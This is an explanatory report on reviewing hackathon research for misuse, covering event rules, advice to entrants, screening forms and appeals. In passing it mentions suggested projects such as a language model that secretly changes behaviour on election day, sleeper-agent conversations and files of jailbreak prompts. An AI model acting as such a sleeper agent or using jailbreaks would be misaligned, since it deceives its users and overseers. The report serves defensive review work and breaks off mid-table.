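# Reviewing open AI research for misuse: screening, restricted release and withdrawal

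## What is reviewed and what can go wrong

Information-hazard review checks, before release, whether a piece of research would make it materially easier to cause harm. AI safety research needs this review because much of it involves finding out how AI systems fail or how people might abuse them, and a description of a weakness can help people exploit it as well as fix it. The review is hardest to arrange at community research events, such as hackathons and research sprints, which admit people from outside the organising body and normally publish what they produce.

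### How a community research event works

Apart Research, which uses weekend hackathons to find and train AI safety researchers, had held 45 of them by November 2025, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports. In *AIxBio Hackathon*, Kamil, who runs the organisation's operations, gave the totals for spring 2026 as more than 55 events and 7,000 participants.

For a 2024 event on AI and democracy, the announcement *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* invited anyone to join, alone or in a team of up to five, and offered starter code and a list of project ideas. Participants started on a Friday evening after an introductory talk and submitted a PDF report early on Monday. A jury of researchers then read the entries. According to *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024), 153 people signed up, about 60 of them submitted work, and the jury divided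 $2,000 among the winners from 23 entries. The organisers put the entries online, with links to the winning teams' code. Promising teams can go on to a "Studio" of four to six weeks and then a fellowship of four to six months, which aims to produce a peer-reviewed paper.

Events have since grown. *Running the Bogota hub*, an organiser's account of a 2026 hackathon with 17 physical sites, records 216 submissions, each a four-to-eight-page report written in 48 hours. That is nearly half as many as Apart's first 45 hackathons produced together.

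Plenty of this work could not hurt anyone. In *Biosecurity Policy Dashboard*, Schumock and Pandya (2026) describe a searchable index of US federal documents on biosecurity, which they built at a hackathon in April 2026. The documents it indexes are government publications. They published their code and search terms, and disclosed that an AI coding tool had drafted the Python, which they then checked. But reviewers receive projects like this alongside ones that simulate attacks.

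A university or company laboratory has several chances to notice a problem before the public sees it. Projects last months, a supervisor knows the author, colleagues read drafts, and the institution has a reputation to lose. Most of these safeguards are missing at an open event. Of the 33 people who came to the Bogotá site, most had never done AI safety research, and two of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand had published any. Organisers may barely know the participants, and one of the winning reports of 2024 credits an author by a single name. Participants also have little time to reconsider their work. *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, the invitation to an early Apart event, gives an average of 17 hours of work per person at the previous event, and in Bogotá a dozen people worked until five in the morning to finish.

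An open weekend event also normally has no ethics board, the committee that approves studies involving people, though a board might not help much with misuse. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, observe that ethical review concentrates on the individuals involved in a study and pays less attention to its wider social effects. They surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of their respondents, 77% thought misuse at least somewhat important to their own work, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and the largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent it. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institutions gave them. The sample is small (48 complete answers, nearly all from Europe and North America), and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the form, so researchers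 in general may pay misuse even less attention. Laboratories are therefore a weaker safeguard than they look. At an open event, though, work is published by default and nobody else reviews it first, unless the organisers add a check, as Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) report doing in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*.

### Information hazards and dual use

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Because potential spread counts, a file on a participant's laptop can be a hazard before anyone uploads it. The paper catalogues such risks but deliberately leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits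 of knowledge, so it gives a reviewer a list of things to look for but no rule for deciding.

Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter most here. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. At an AI event, the equivalent might be a file of prompts that reliably get a model past its safety training. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just showing that something can work is enough to make others try it.

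An *attention hazard* can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom notes that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. This is awkward for events meant to demonstrate threats. The ideas suggested in 2024 included a language model that changes its behaviour on election day and agents that skew opinion polls. The organisers wanted vivid demonstrations in order to reach decision-makers, but they could not control who else saw them.

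People disagree about how much weight attention hazards deserve. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, collected the main positions in a set of reading notes. One is that discussing public knowledge is not a hazard, and that so many dangers are already published that discussion can hardly make things worse. Another is that a typical criminal is not a mastermind and may pick up an idea from others that he would never have had himself. The notes cite the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but became frequent only after publicity. How much weight attention hazards deserve depends on who is likely to misuse the information. An impulsive amateur may learn a good deal from a hackathon report that repeats the open literature, while a state weapons programme learns little.

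"Dual-use" describes the thing itself, not the spread of knowledge about it. European Union export rules apply the term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Kaffee and colleagues find this too narrow for language technology, because their respondents worried about fraud, disinformation and surveillance as well as military use. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of artefacts that were developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation, and projects whose main purpose is already harmful. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to mean that the same model can serve legitimate and illegitimate ends. The broader sense suits review before release better, because malicious reuse has not happened yet and a reviewer can only judge whether the thing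 lends itself to it.

One of the 2024 winners, Mayowa Osibodu, built a tool that identifies misinformation in a text and then writes two replies, one that counters the falsehood and one that amplifies it. The same skill makes both replies good. Other protective projects can also be misused, though less obviously, and several appear in BlueDot Impact's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a page of advice for people on its biosecurity course and at its hackathons. A benchmark (a standard test) of whether AI models can assist with dangerous biology helps developers restrain those models, but it also shows malicious users which model to choose. A detailed list of gaps in a defence can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. BlueDot Impact treats dual use as a matter of degree, with some work suitable for the open, some for controlled settings and some requiring serious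 information security, and warns that good intentions do not remove the risk.

### What a team hands over

An event publishes artefacts as well as papers. An artefact is anything released with or instead of a paper, such as code, data, prompts, a demo or model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work). Some outputs of a project can be much more hazardous than others.

"Artificial Advocates", another 2024 winner, showed how AI could undermine the systems through which US federal agencies collect public comments. The work included generating realistic comments in bulk, forging higher-quality ones in the style of influential organisations, and building a tool that puts a comment on letterhead with the organisation's logo. The table traces this attack through six kinds of output. The rows for the dataset and the weights are hypothetical, added to complete the comparison.

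| Output | In this example | What an imitator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | AI can flood a comment system with forgeries | A method, a tool and convincing text |
| Result | Readers are often unsure which comments are real | The same, but with evidence that the effort pays |
| Method | The steps for writing varied or targeted comments | Time and some skill to rebuild the tool |
| Dataset | A collection of finished forgeries | A way to submit them before the agency learns to recognise them |
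| Code | The program that writes and formats a comment | Access to a language model |
| Weights | A model trained specially for forging comments | A computer that can run it; no provider could cut off access |

In this case the hazard grows roughly from the top of the table to the bottom, because the idea was hardly new and most of the harm comes from the labour a finished tool saves. In other cases the order can reverse. In Bostrom's fission example, much of the danger is in one sentence, and a passage in Nonlinear's notes makes the same point about misuse in general, that reaching the key insight may be harder than all the steps after it. A reviewer who checks only the code repository would miss a project like that.

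The dataset row also shows a drawback of removing the most usable artefact. An agency would want a collection of forged comments to test a filter.

Judging research for quality does not settle whether it could be misused, and may reward the same features that make misuse a concern. One judge praised "Artificial Advocates" because its demonstration was convincing and showed a concrete threat to the democratic process. Those are good reasons for a prize, but also reasons to ask who else could use the tool.

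### Which failures review can address

A team can harm people while carrying out its research, as well as by publishing work that readers misuse. "Artificial Advocates" tested its forgeries on 38 volunteers, and any study with human subjects raises questions of consent and deception. If the team had submitted forged comments to a real agency, it would have done harm even if it had never published the work.

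Results from a weekend's work are also at obvious risk of being false. One 2024 judge, Esben Kran, advised the same team to add a measure of statistical spread to its survey, then found the standard errors in the appendix. Judges could overlook a wrong figure in the same way. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes false findings, but a mistaken claim that a safeguard works could still lead people to rely on that safeguard. An attack that does not work is poor research but a small hazard. Reviewers of weekend projects often have to judge the danger of a method before anyone knows whether it works.

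This report is about misuse. It discusses harm during the research and false results only where they led to a withdrawal, meaning the removal or restriction of an output after it was public.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer can release something dangerous or suppress something useful. The argument for fearing the first error more is that releasing information is much harder to undo than withholding it. Once strangers have copied a repository, its owner can delete only the original. At an open event, many people decide independently whether to publish, and one bad decision is enough to release something dangerous. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

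The second error does more harm than it seems to. Nonlinear's notes list several risks of secrecy, including lost progress, researchers who cannot see how their work fits with that of others, and talented people who stay away from a field that looks empty. Outsiders also cannot correct flawed ideas they never see. Kaffee and colleagues point out that limiting access shuts out people with legitimate purposes too. Newcomers may miss out on further support, because programmes such as Apart's use their reports to decide whom to select. In a survey of effective altruists, a community that works on catastrophic risks among other causes, some respondents thought certain groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts in the field consider necessary.

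A reviewer who is too strict gets little correction, because nobody has reason to complain about a useful paper that never appeared. Wrongly approving a harmful release is easier to notice, since the harm may eventually bring it to light.

Suppression can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. It is unclear how often this happens, because most accounts repeat the same ten or so examples and leave out successful suppressions, which tend to go unnoticed.

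## Setting an event's scope and rules before it opens

Organisers have the most control over a project before it starts, when they choose the topics, write the instructions and set the conditions of entry. Telling a team before a weekend event that it may not publish a working attack can keep it from wasting the whole weekend's work. Advance rules also make a refusal easier to accept, since the team entered knowing that one was possible.

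### Choosing the tracks at the AIxBio Hackathon

Apart Research, BlueDot Impact and Cambridge Biosecurity Hub ran the AIxBio Hackathon from 24 to 26 April 2026, online and at sites in London, Berlin and San Francisco. Much of it concerned synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and the careful ones screen each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, often have no such screening built in. Kamil told prospective entrants they needed no biosecurity experience.

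The organisers divided the event into four tracks. The last column of the table is an inference from the track descriptions, not the organisers' own assessment.

| Track | Sponsor | Task | What a careless report could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA Screening & Synthesis Controls | Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Build and test tools that screen DNA orders | Which dangerous orders a tool misses |
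| Benchtop Synthesizer Security | Sentinel Bio | Add screening and tamper-resistant records to the machines | How to get round a machine's controls |
| Pandemic Early Warning | Equistamp | Detect outbreaks from public health and environmental data | Where surveillance is weakest |
| AI Biosecurity Tools | Fourth Eon Bio | Make risk-assessment and data tools for defenders | Depends on the tool |

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues set out the safeguards in an abstract they wrote before the event. The organisers had turned down proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures by asking teams to look for ways through them. Reviewers would check submissions for information hazards before publication, and the organisers would hold back code and data that reviewers flagged as lowering the barriers to misuse. The event would also include a session on responsible disclosure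 norms and recognising information hazards. More than 40 judges from biosecurity and AI safety organisations would score the entries, and the sponsors would supply mentors and judges.

The organisers expected more than 100 teams. More than 550 people signed up and teams submitted more than 85 projects, according to the *Program* of CyberBio26, a workshop on the security of biological systems where the winners presented. Over 40 reviewers wrote more than 220 reviews, or between two and three per project. The programme doesn't list how many outputs reviewers restricted, so nobody outside the event can tell whether the review caught any risky outputs or whether there were any.

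The organisers had refused tracks devoted to stress-testing, but some stress-testing still took place inside a defensive track. One winning team, Capiti, identified weaknesses in several existing screening tools that arise when AI redesigns a protein, then built a model and a physical device to address them. Its poster title begins, after the project's name, with the word "Bypassing". Another winner, SplitScreen, compared ways of detecting customers who divide up a suspicious order to hide it.

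That was probably unavoidable, because a team can hardly show that a new screening tool is better without showing what the old one misses, and the organisers had themselves invited teams to benchmark an open-source screener. Refusing a track affects what most people set out to do, and it stops the organisers from offering prizes for attacks as such. But it does not settle what a defensive team may publish about the flaws it finds. Organisers need a second rule that covers outputs. They could, for example, let teams report how often a tool failed but require them to withhold the test sequences until a reviewer has seen them.

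Other people may also see a project before it is published. BlueDot Impact's registration page for the London site, *AI x Bio Hackathon*, scheduled demonstrations for Sunday afternoon, when teams would show what they had built and get feedback. Everyone in the room could therefore learn of a hazardous result before a reviewer had read the report. Organisers could address this by asking any team that has found a weakness to speak to a mentor before presenting it.

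### Inviting demonstrations of harm

Two years earlier, Apart had asked participants to demonstrate harm. In the call for its May 2024 AI x Democracy event, *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, Esben Kran, then Apart's director, argued that surprisingly little work showed concrete risks from AI to democratic institutions. Demonstrations could reach decision-makers and also inform tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Besides the sleeper agents and skewed polls, the suggested projects included using a language model to draft bills that look uncontroversial but indirectly affect a more contentious policy.

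Kran recognised that some projects might be risky if teams spread them irresponsibly. He asked entrants to propose ways of reducing the risks they demonstrated, and said that Apart follows its Responsible Disclosure Policy for all its events and publications. The organisers later linked to the code of all four winning teams, including the generator of forged public comments and sample conversations with sleeper agents. Kran did not describe the policy in the call and its contents are not known, so it is unclear whether the policy allowed this or was not applied.

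In a funding application from around the start of 2024, Apart Research described sharing as its default, subject to an "info-hazard policy". The application listed publishing work that helps dangerous capabilities disproportionately compared with safety as one way the organisation might fail. To prevent this, Apart proposed to "define and refine" its publication policy to include internal and external review for information hazards. So a few months before the event, Apart still had to work out at least part of its review process. It is unclear whether the information-hazard policy, the publication policy and the Responsible Disclosure Policy were the same document.

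The two events should not have had identical rules in any case. A federal agency that learns how easily AI can forge comments can change how it collects and weighs them, but a biological weakness may have no quick fix. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) note that computer security defenders can usually patch a flaw with some effort, and conclude that patching a specific flaw in a biological system will often be vastly harder. A demonstration that persuades officials to act is more useful when there is something they can do. This supports inviting demonstrations in one field and refusing them in another, but does not excuse publishing a finished tool when a description or a video would have persuaded the same officials.

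### What participants are told

BlueDot Impact's advice on dual-use projects is short enough to read before a team has chosen its project. It has four steps.

1. **Find experienced mentors.** BlueDot Impact calls this the most important step, because senior people have seen projects go wrong and know funders and policymakers who can help.
2. **Check your reasoning with others before acting.** This is a precaution against the unilateralist's curse.
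3. **Consider whether the work belongs somewhere else.** Some projects need an organisation with government relationships, security clearances and established procedures for sensitive material.
4. **Think about the outputs before creating them.** A team should ask who would benefit if it released its dataset, tool or benchmark to everyone. If the answer includes people who might cause harm, the team needs a plan for controlled access, or should reconsider whether to make the thing at all.

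People who remain unsure should treat the uncertainty as a warning and contact a course facilitator or an experienced professional. BlueDot Impact also tells teams to find out whether defenders want a tool before building it, since a tool that only malicious people use is worse than no tool. This test is useful at hackathons, where teams often choose a project because they can finish it in time.

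Participants can take the fourth step on their own, but the first and third are harder at an open event. A newcomer may not know any senior people, so the organisers have to supply mentors. A team that discovers during the event that its idea belongs in a secure government laboratory has no way of moving it there, so "take it elsewhere" usually means choosing another project.

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote guidance on conversation, which Will Saunter adapted for BlueDot's pandemics course. It is a work in progress, not an official policy. They advise newcomers not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology, to use well-known historical examples when discussing threats, and to work on defences that help against many threats at once. They also advise consulting others before taking independent steps such as writing a blog post or launching a hackathon. On this view, organisers can act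 unilaterally just as participants can.

Their list of examples is more useful than the general advice because it shows where they would draw the line. They regard it as generally safe to say that some DNA companies do not screen orders adequately, but consider a list of those companies a hazard. People can discuss an imaginary respiratory virus that kills nearly everyone it infects, so long as they do not speculate about its biology. They can also discuss what AI models know about making classic weapons such as anthrax, including published ways of measuring that knowledge, but discussing a model's ability to devise new weapons could be hazardous. Organisers in other fields could write similar pairs of examples. In cybersecurity, teams might freely discuss AI agents' ability to find flaws in a type of software, but keep private a list of particular systems that nobody has repaired.

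Two arguments support this degree of caution. One is historical. In a 1999 email, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. The other is a calculation, which Bakerlee and Alexanian call contrived. Suppose a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and somebody will rediscover and publicise it in exactly ten years. If everyone who knows of it now stays silent, the world faces the danger for 20 years. If someone reveals it today, the world faces it for 30. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to time, revealing it today raises the 5% to 7.5%.

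They say the result adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe. That is right only if the original 5% was itself a probability of catastrophe. If it was a share of the total risk, as their wording suggests, the total grows by one fortieth, so a total risk of 10% would become 10.25%. The argument still holds, since even a small addition to a risk of this size matters, but it is much less dramatic.

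The email is also relevant to how organisers advertise. Organisers should apply the rules they write for entrants to their own publicity. The London registration page opened with a claim that AI can already evade many of the best defences in biosecurity, and named a jailbroken model and the viruses concerned. BlueDot Impact was addressing people who might build better defences, and the facts were already public, but the open web page used the kind of example that a participant would have been told to handle carefully.

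Where the rules appear may matter as much as what they are. *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* advises organisers to put everything participants need to know in the submission template, because participants spend most of their time in it. It also warns that teams use the judging criteria to decide what to prioritise. The criteria at the AIxBio Hackathon were novelty, impact, rigour and clarity, so handling a hazard well would not have earned a team points unless a judge counted it as rigour.

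A template can at least make a team write about dual use. *SECURE MAXX*, an AIxBio entry by Boxo, Jia and colleagues, includes dual use in the heading of its discussion section. The team built a tool that an AI model can use to check whether a piece of DNA is dangerous, so that the model can refuse to help. They acknowledged that an attacker could mine the tool's descriptions and its small database for the same information, and called the problem intractable because any blacklist made for defenders is also useful to attackers. Encryption or limits on how often people can query the tool might give some protection. Their report lists the code repository with a note asking readers to request access.

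### Asking in confidence

Participants need someone they can tell about a worrying result without spreading it. The usual channels at a hackathon are bad for this because a message in the main chat may reach hundreds of strangers, and an email attachment creates copies that nobody can track.

Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people to report a concern without putting sensitive details in the first email or form. They offer to arrange a safer way to discuss those details, such as a phone call, and the sender can stay anonymous. A first message might read, "I think our project has a problem that should not be public. Please call me today." This gives the reviewer enough information to respond while revealing almost nothing to an eavesdropper.

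They also name the people to contact and note that one of them does not award grants. This is sensible, because someone who hopes for funding may not want to confess a mistake to a person who could provide it. The same problem arises at an event where the judges also choose who gets a fellowship, so at least one contact should have no say over prizes or places.

Sometimes the problem is a conversation already under way. The guidance suggests four responses:

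- interrupt and say that the subject is making you uncomfortable, which is easier if the group has agreed beforehand that anyone may do so;
- reframe the question around a historical case or a hypothetical one with no technical detail;
- change the subject without explaining why, if an explanation would draw attention to the hazard;
- leave it for now and speak privately to the person or the facilitator afterwards.

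The third option protects the information but can reduce trust, since people may notice that somebody is steering them away from a topic. It is also too weak for a team working on a project, because a team that does not know a topic is dangerous may return to it.

Teams that test a company's AI model can also ask the company whether their research is allowed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires people who report flaws in its systems to obey the law. They must not trick its staff into giving them access, demand payment as a condition of disclosure, or threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. Anthropic gives an address for anyone who wants to check, before proceeding, whether their research is within the rules. An organiser can find such addresses for the main companies in an hour or so and put them in the template, which is much quicker than having each team look for them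 during the event.

### What submitters agree to, and who decides

Advice leaves the decision with the participant, so organisers who want to be able to withhold something need the participant's agreement, ideally at registration. The terms that entrants accepted at the AIxBio Hackathon are not known. The London organisers reserved the right to approve each registration but published no criteria for doing so.

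The African Population and Health Research Center's *Hackathon participant agreement*, for example, requires every team to put its submission in a public code repository, under an open-source licence, within seven days of the final judging. A winning team also transfers its rights in the submission to the host institution. These terms suit an organiser who wants the results used as widely as possible. For a hazardous project they would be close to the worst available, because a team that kept its code private would breach the agreement, and a reviewer would have at most a week after the judging to object.

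An event with an information-hazard review needs terms that do the opposite. Most importantly, teams should promise not to publish while the review is going on. Under APHRC's terms, the team owns its code during the event, and the same is probably true at most hackathons that make no other arrangement. An organiser who declines to post a dangerous repository controls only the event's website, so without that promise the team can legitimately upload the same files elsewhere that evening. Submitters should also agree that the organisers may publish a report without its code or data, and may take an entry down later if somebody discovers a problem.

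The last of these promises is weaker if the team has used an open-source licence, because people who already have a copy can generally continue to use it and pass it on, even if the organisers remove it from their own site. It is safer to delay the licence until the review is over.

The terms should also protect the team. A team that gives organisers an open-ended right to withhold its work can't know when, or whether, they will reach a decision. Setting a deadline, giving reasons in writing and naming someone to hear appeals would take organisers little effort. These steps would also produce a record of refusals, which reviewers otherwise lack.

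Settling who decides is harder when several bodies run an event together. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues do not identify who made the final decision in April 2026. With three organising bodies and more than 40 reviewers, the unilateralist's curse can affect reviewers as well as participants. If any one reviewer can approve a release, the least cautious reviewer effectively decides. One remedy is to let any reviewer put a project on hold and let only a small named group lift the hold. This gives the same power to the most nervous reviewer, which is why the deadline and the appeal matter. Organisers should publish the names before the event so that a worried team knows whose answer counts.

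### Two stricter models

iGEM, an annual synthetic-biology competition where student teams engineer living things, has an older and more formal safety programme than any AI hackathon. Teams describe their projects on safety forms, the competition restricts which organisms they may use, and a team that wants to use anything else must check in and get approval first. iGEM therefore checks the work while it is still a plan and easy to change. The check also covers laboratory accidents, which a review before publication would come too late to prevent.

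This model limits openness only slightly, because teams whose plans pass can publish their work as usual. But someone with the right expertise has to read the forms and answer the requests, and teams have to wait for the answers. A wait of several days is tolerable in an iGEM project, which lasts for months, but it would take up an entire weekend event.

A much lighter version might still work. Each team could fill in a short form on Friday night saying what it plans to build and release, and only teams whose answers touch a published list of sensitive topics would have to talk to a reviewer before starting. The event that included the Bogotá hub had 216 submissions, so spending ten minutes on every form at an event that size would take 36 hours. If one team in ten needed a conversation, reviewers would hold about 22, which a few people could manage in an evening. Weekend projects tend to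 change direction after they start, so teams would have to update their forms.

Some companies run bounty programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws in their products and require confidentiality. This allows work that an open event should refuse, such as a sustained attempt to defeat a safeguard against biological misuse, because the result goes only to the people who can repair the flaw. This is also the least open model. Other developers with the same flaw may never hear of it, outside researchers cannot check whether the company repaired it, and testers have nothing to show future employers. The lack of public credit hurts newcomers most, because they often enter hackathons to get a first piece of public work.

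The company also has to choose testers, draw up contracts and verify each report. It may choose testers who turn out to be untrustworthy. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small groups of trusted people from privately looking for biological threats, partly because trustworthiness is hard to judge. They cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow even though he had passed the agency's checks. A contract gives the company a remedy only after a tester has leaked the information.

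The open model's main burden is reviewing submissions after the deadline. If each of the 220 reviews at the AIxBio Hackathon took half an hour, which is only an assumption, reviewers spent 110 hours on them, and they were scoring quality as well as, or perhaps instead of, looking for hazards. Volunteers may spend that much time on interesting projects, but they are less likely to spend it searching every repository for a dangerous file. Organisers who promise such a check should find people to do it before they open registration.

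## Screening submissions

Screening starts when submissions come in, usually all at about the same time. The organisers have to find the few that could help someone cause harm, without delaying the others for long or asking a handful of experts to read everything. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. The team hands in a short statement of how others could misuse its work and what it wants to release.
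2. A trained volunteer sorts the submission as clear, unclear or hazardous.
3. An expert reads everything in the unclear and hazardous groups, which stay private in the meantime.
4. The organisers decide and write down their reasons.
5. A team that disagrees can appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

### The team's own statement

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research institute RAND. A project leader first says whether the work is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known type or make an existing hazard worse. Anyone who answers "no" can stop. The others describe the information, who might exploit it, how severe the harm could be, how to reduce it and what benefits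 the world would lose if the information stayed private. This first form usually takes less than half an hour. Approved projects fill in a longer form within eight weeks, and everyone repeats both forms before publication so that reviewers can compare the answers and notice unexpected hazards.

A half-hour form is too long for a team that has just finished a 48-hour project, so an event needs a one-page form. Two questions are worth borrowing from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI's *AI tool risk identification* (2026) asks applicants to rate from 1 to 4 how much their tool would help a skilled person do harm and, separately, how much it would lower the barrier for someone without expertise. The two ratings can differ a great deal, since a tool that saves a specialist an afternoon may let an amateur do something he couldn't do before. Applicants sign the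 form and promise to report any change in the risk.

The page should also list every repository, dataset, demo and outside link so that reviewers know what to check, and it should note any part that an AI tool wrote and nobody on the team has read.

Authors' statements cannot settle whether a submission could be misused, because newcomers who do not recognise a hazard will answer "no" in good faith and some authors will answer falsely. In 2026, the position-paper track at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required authors to state how they had used AI and to confirm that they had written the paper substantially themselves. NeurIPS (2026) then concluded that so many submissions appeared to break the rule that it could not rely on the declarations. The chairs rejected 22 papers whose authors had denied using AI or said nothing about it, because detection software attributed at least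 half the text to AI. People may be more honest about misuse than about AI writing, but reviewers should still open submissions whose authors answered "no".

### Sorting by content

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, publishes *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* for funders of life science research. The guide starts with a rapid screen. A proposal needs closer attention if it involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics, a change that could make a biological agent capable of large-scale harm, or an agent whose potential for such harm is unknown. All other proposals go through the funder's ordinary checks. For each flagged proposal, the funder assesses how large and how likely the harm is, weighs it against the benefits and asks whether safer research could achieve the same end. The last step is to agree on precautions, including a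 plan for handling sensitive results before publication and a plan to stop work and tell the funder if something unexpectedly dangerous turns up. NTI tells funders in *Risky Business* that they don't need to be biosecurity experts to use the guide, which suggests that trained volunteers could do a similar first sort at an event.

NTI's guide would not cover most weekend projects on AI and biology, including those at the AIxBio Hackathon. The funder first asks whether the research is entirely computational. If it is, the rapid screen ends and the funder has to use whatever guidelines it already has, because NTI is still developing guidance for such work. NTI also excludes proposals that use AI to design organisms or sequences that someone could then make, and promises a separate framework for them. CEPI's form covers computational tools, from language models to agents, but it relies on applicants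 to score themselves and sets no score at which CEPI would refuse a project.

NTI's shortcut of having funders assess risk only for proposals they have already shortlisted on merit also doesn't work for an event that publishes every entry. It is sensible for funders because a proposal without money often doesn't go ahead. The event can't limit its review to prize candidates, since losing projects are just as public as winning ones.

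It is better to screen submissions by what they would enable someone to do than by a list of alarming words or organisms. Lists are easy to follow, but Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that such lists cannot keep up with new technology and can make people feel safer than they are. The paper recommends that tests of AI models concentrate on what a model enables someone to do, whichever pathogen is involved. The same reasoning applies to submissions. A list containing "jailbreak" would flag many of the entries at an AI security event and miss a dangerous one that used another word.

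Four questions about content should do better. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Question | Usually clear | Needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give steps? | It describes an attack in general terms | A reader could follow the instructions without working anything out |
| Does it name targets? | The team attacked a system it built itself | It identifies products, organisations or people that are still exposed |
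| Does it include working code? | The code analyses results or draws graphs | The code carries out the attack, or would after small changes |
| Does it list unfixed weaknesses? | It reports how often a defence fails | It shows which inputs get past the defence |

A submission is clear if its four answers are all in the middle column. It is unclear if one answer is in the last column, a file is missing, or a reviewer can't tell. It is hazardous if several answers are in the last column, or if a single answer there concerns mass casualties. Experts read the unclear and hazardous submissions, starting with the hazardous ones. The organisers should immediately restrict access to the hazardous submissions' files and ask the teams not to share them.

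The questions are about usable detail, so a report whose danger lies in a single idea would pass them. The volunteer should be free to mark a report "unclear" just because it seems to describe a new way to hurt people.

### Opening the repository

A submission's repository can contain material open to misuse that the report leaves out. Suppose a team tests 500 prompts against a model's safety training and reports only that 12% succeeded. The team needed a record of which prompts worked to calculate that figure, and the file is probably still in the results folder. A volunteer who reads only the PDF would miss it.

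The volunteer should check the whole file list, including the data and output folders, the saved output of any notebooks, and anything the report links to elsewhere. Code repositories normally keep earlier versions, so a deleted file may still be available in the history. If the organisers ask a team to remove something, publishing a fresh copy without the history is safer than deleting the file from the old one. The organisers should also record which version the reviewer saw, because a team can change a repository after approval.

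### Expert review, the record and appeals

The expert estimates how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. Under the RAND procedure, reviewers rate each from 1 to 5 and use a grid to place the project in one of four risk groups. For example, a project rated 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact has an intermediate risk, and the suggested response is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive data.

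Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone. Its lowest likelihood band can contain both a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance, so two projects in the same square may differ a hundredfold in expected harm. They advise particular care with very unlikely but very grave events, the kind that worry people most about biology. For such projects, the expert's written reasons are more useful than the scores.

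When a hazard is unusually new, severe or hard to judge, RAND calls in an independent panel of internal and external experts to advise the centre's leadership, which makes the decision. Event organisers could do the same by keeping a few outside specialists on call to advise the small named group that has the power to lift a hold.

CEPI's form lets reviewers record that they have too little information to decide. Organisers should include this option, since volunteers without it may guess. The record of each decision should include the version reviewed, the answers to the four questions, the names of those who decided, their reasons and any conditions. It should refer to hazardous material without describing it in detail, so that the log does not become a convenient index of the event's most dangerous results. Atanda and colleagues also suggest publishing anonymised cases or totals, which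 for an event could be the numbers of projects flagged and restricted.

NeurIPS offers a partial model for appeals. The chairs had strong but not decisive evidence against 123 papers and gave the authors until 15 June 2026 to respond. The authors could submit a version history showing their text before and after they used AI, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance, so they knew in advance what would count as proof. But the team that had flagged the papers also judged the replies, and authors normally could not appeal decisions on another 178 papers.

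Reviewers who suspect that a submission creates a hazard should first tell the team what harm they expect and who might cause it, since the team can't rebut an unexplained suspicion. The team could then argue that equally usable material is already public, that someone has fixed the weakness, or that removing one file would solve the problem. The files should stay private until someone other than the reviewers has decided.

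### How many flags are wrong

A flag should lead to a second reading, not straight to a refusal. For example, suppose an event receives 100 submissions, five of them hazardous, and a volunteer catches 80% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The volunteer would flag four hazardous submissions and nine or ten harmless ones.

The volunteer catches four of the five hazards but also flags, on average, 9.5 of the 95 harmless submissions. Only four of the 13.5 flags are right, so if the organisers refused every flagged project, about seven out of ten refusals would be mistakes. The proportion of mistakes rises as hazards get rarer. With one hazardous submission in 100, the same volunteer would flag about 10.7, and fewer than one of them would be right.

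Now suppose two volunteers read every submission independently, and either can flag it. Each misses a hazard one time in five, so both miss it one time in 25, and the expected number of missed hazards falls from 1 to 0.2. Both clear a harmless submission 81% of the time, so at least one wrongly flags the other 19%, or about 18 submissions.

| Arrangement | Total flagged | Rightly flagged | Hazards missed |
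|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.5 | 4 | 1 |
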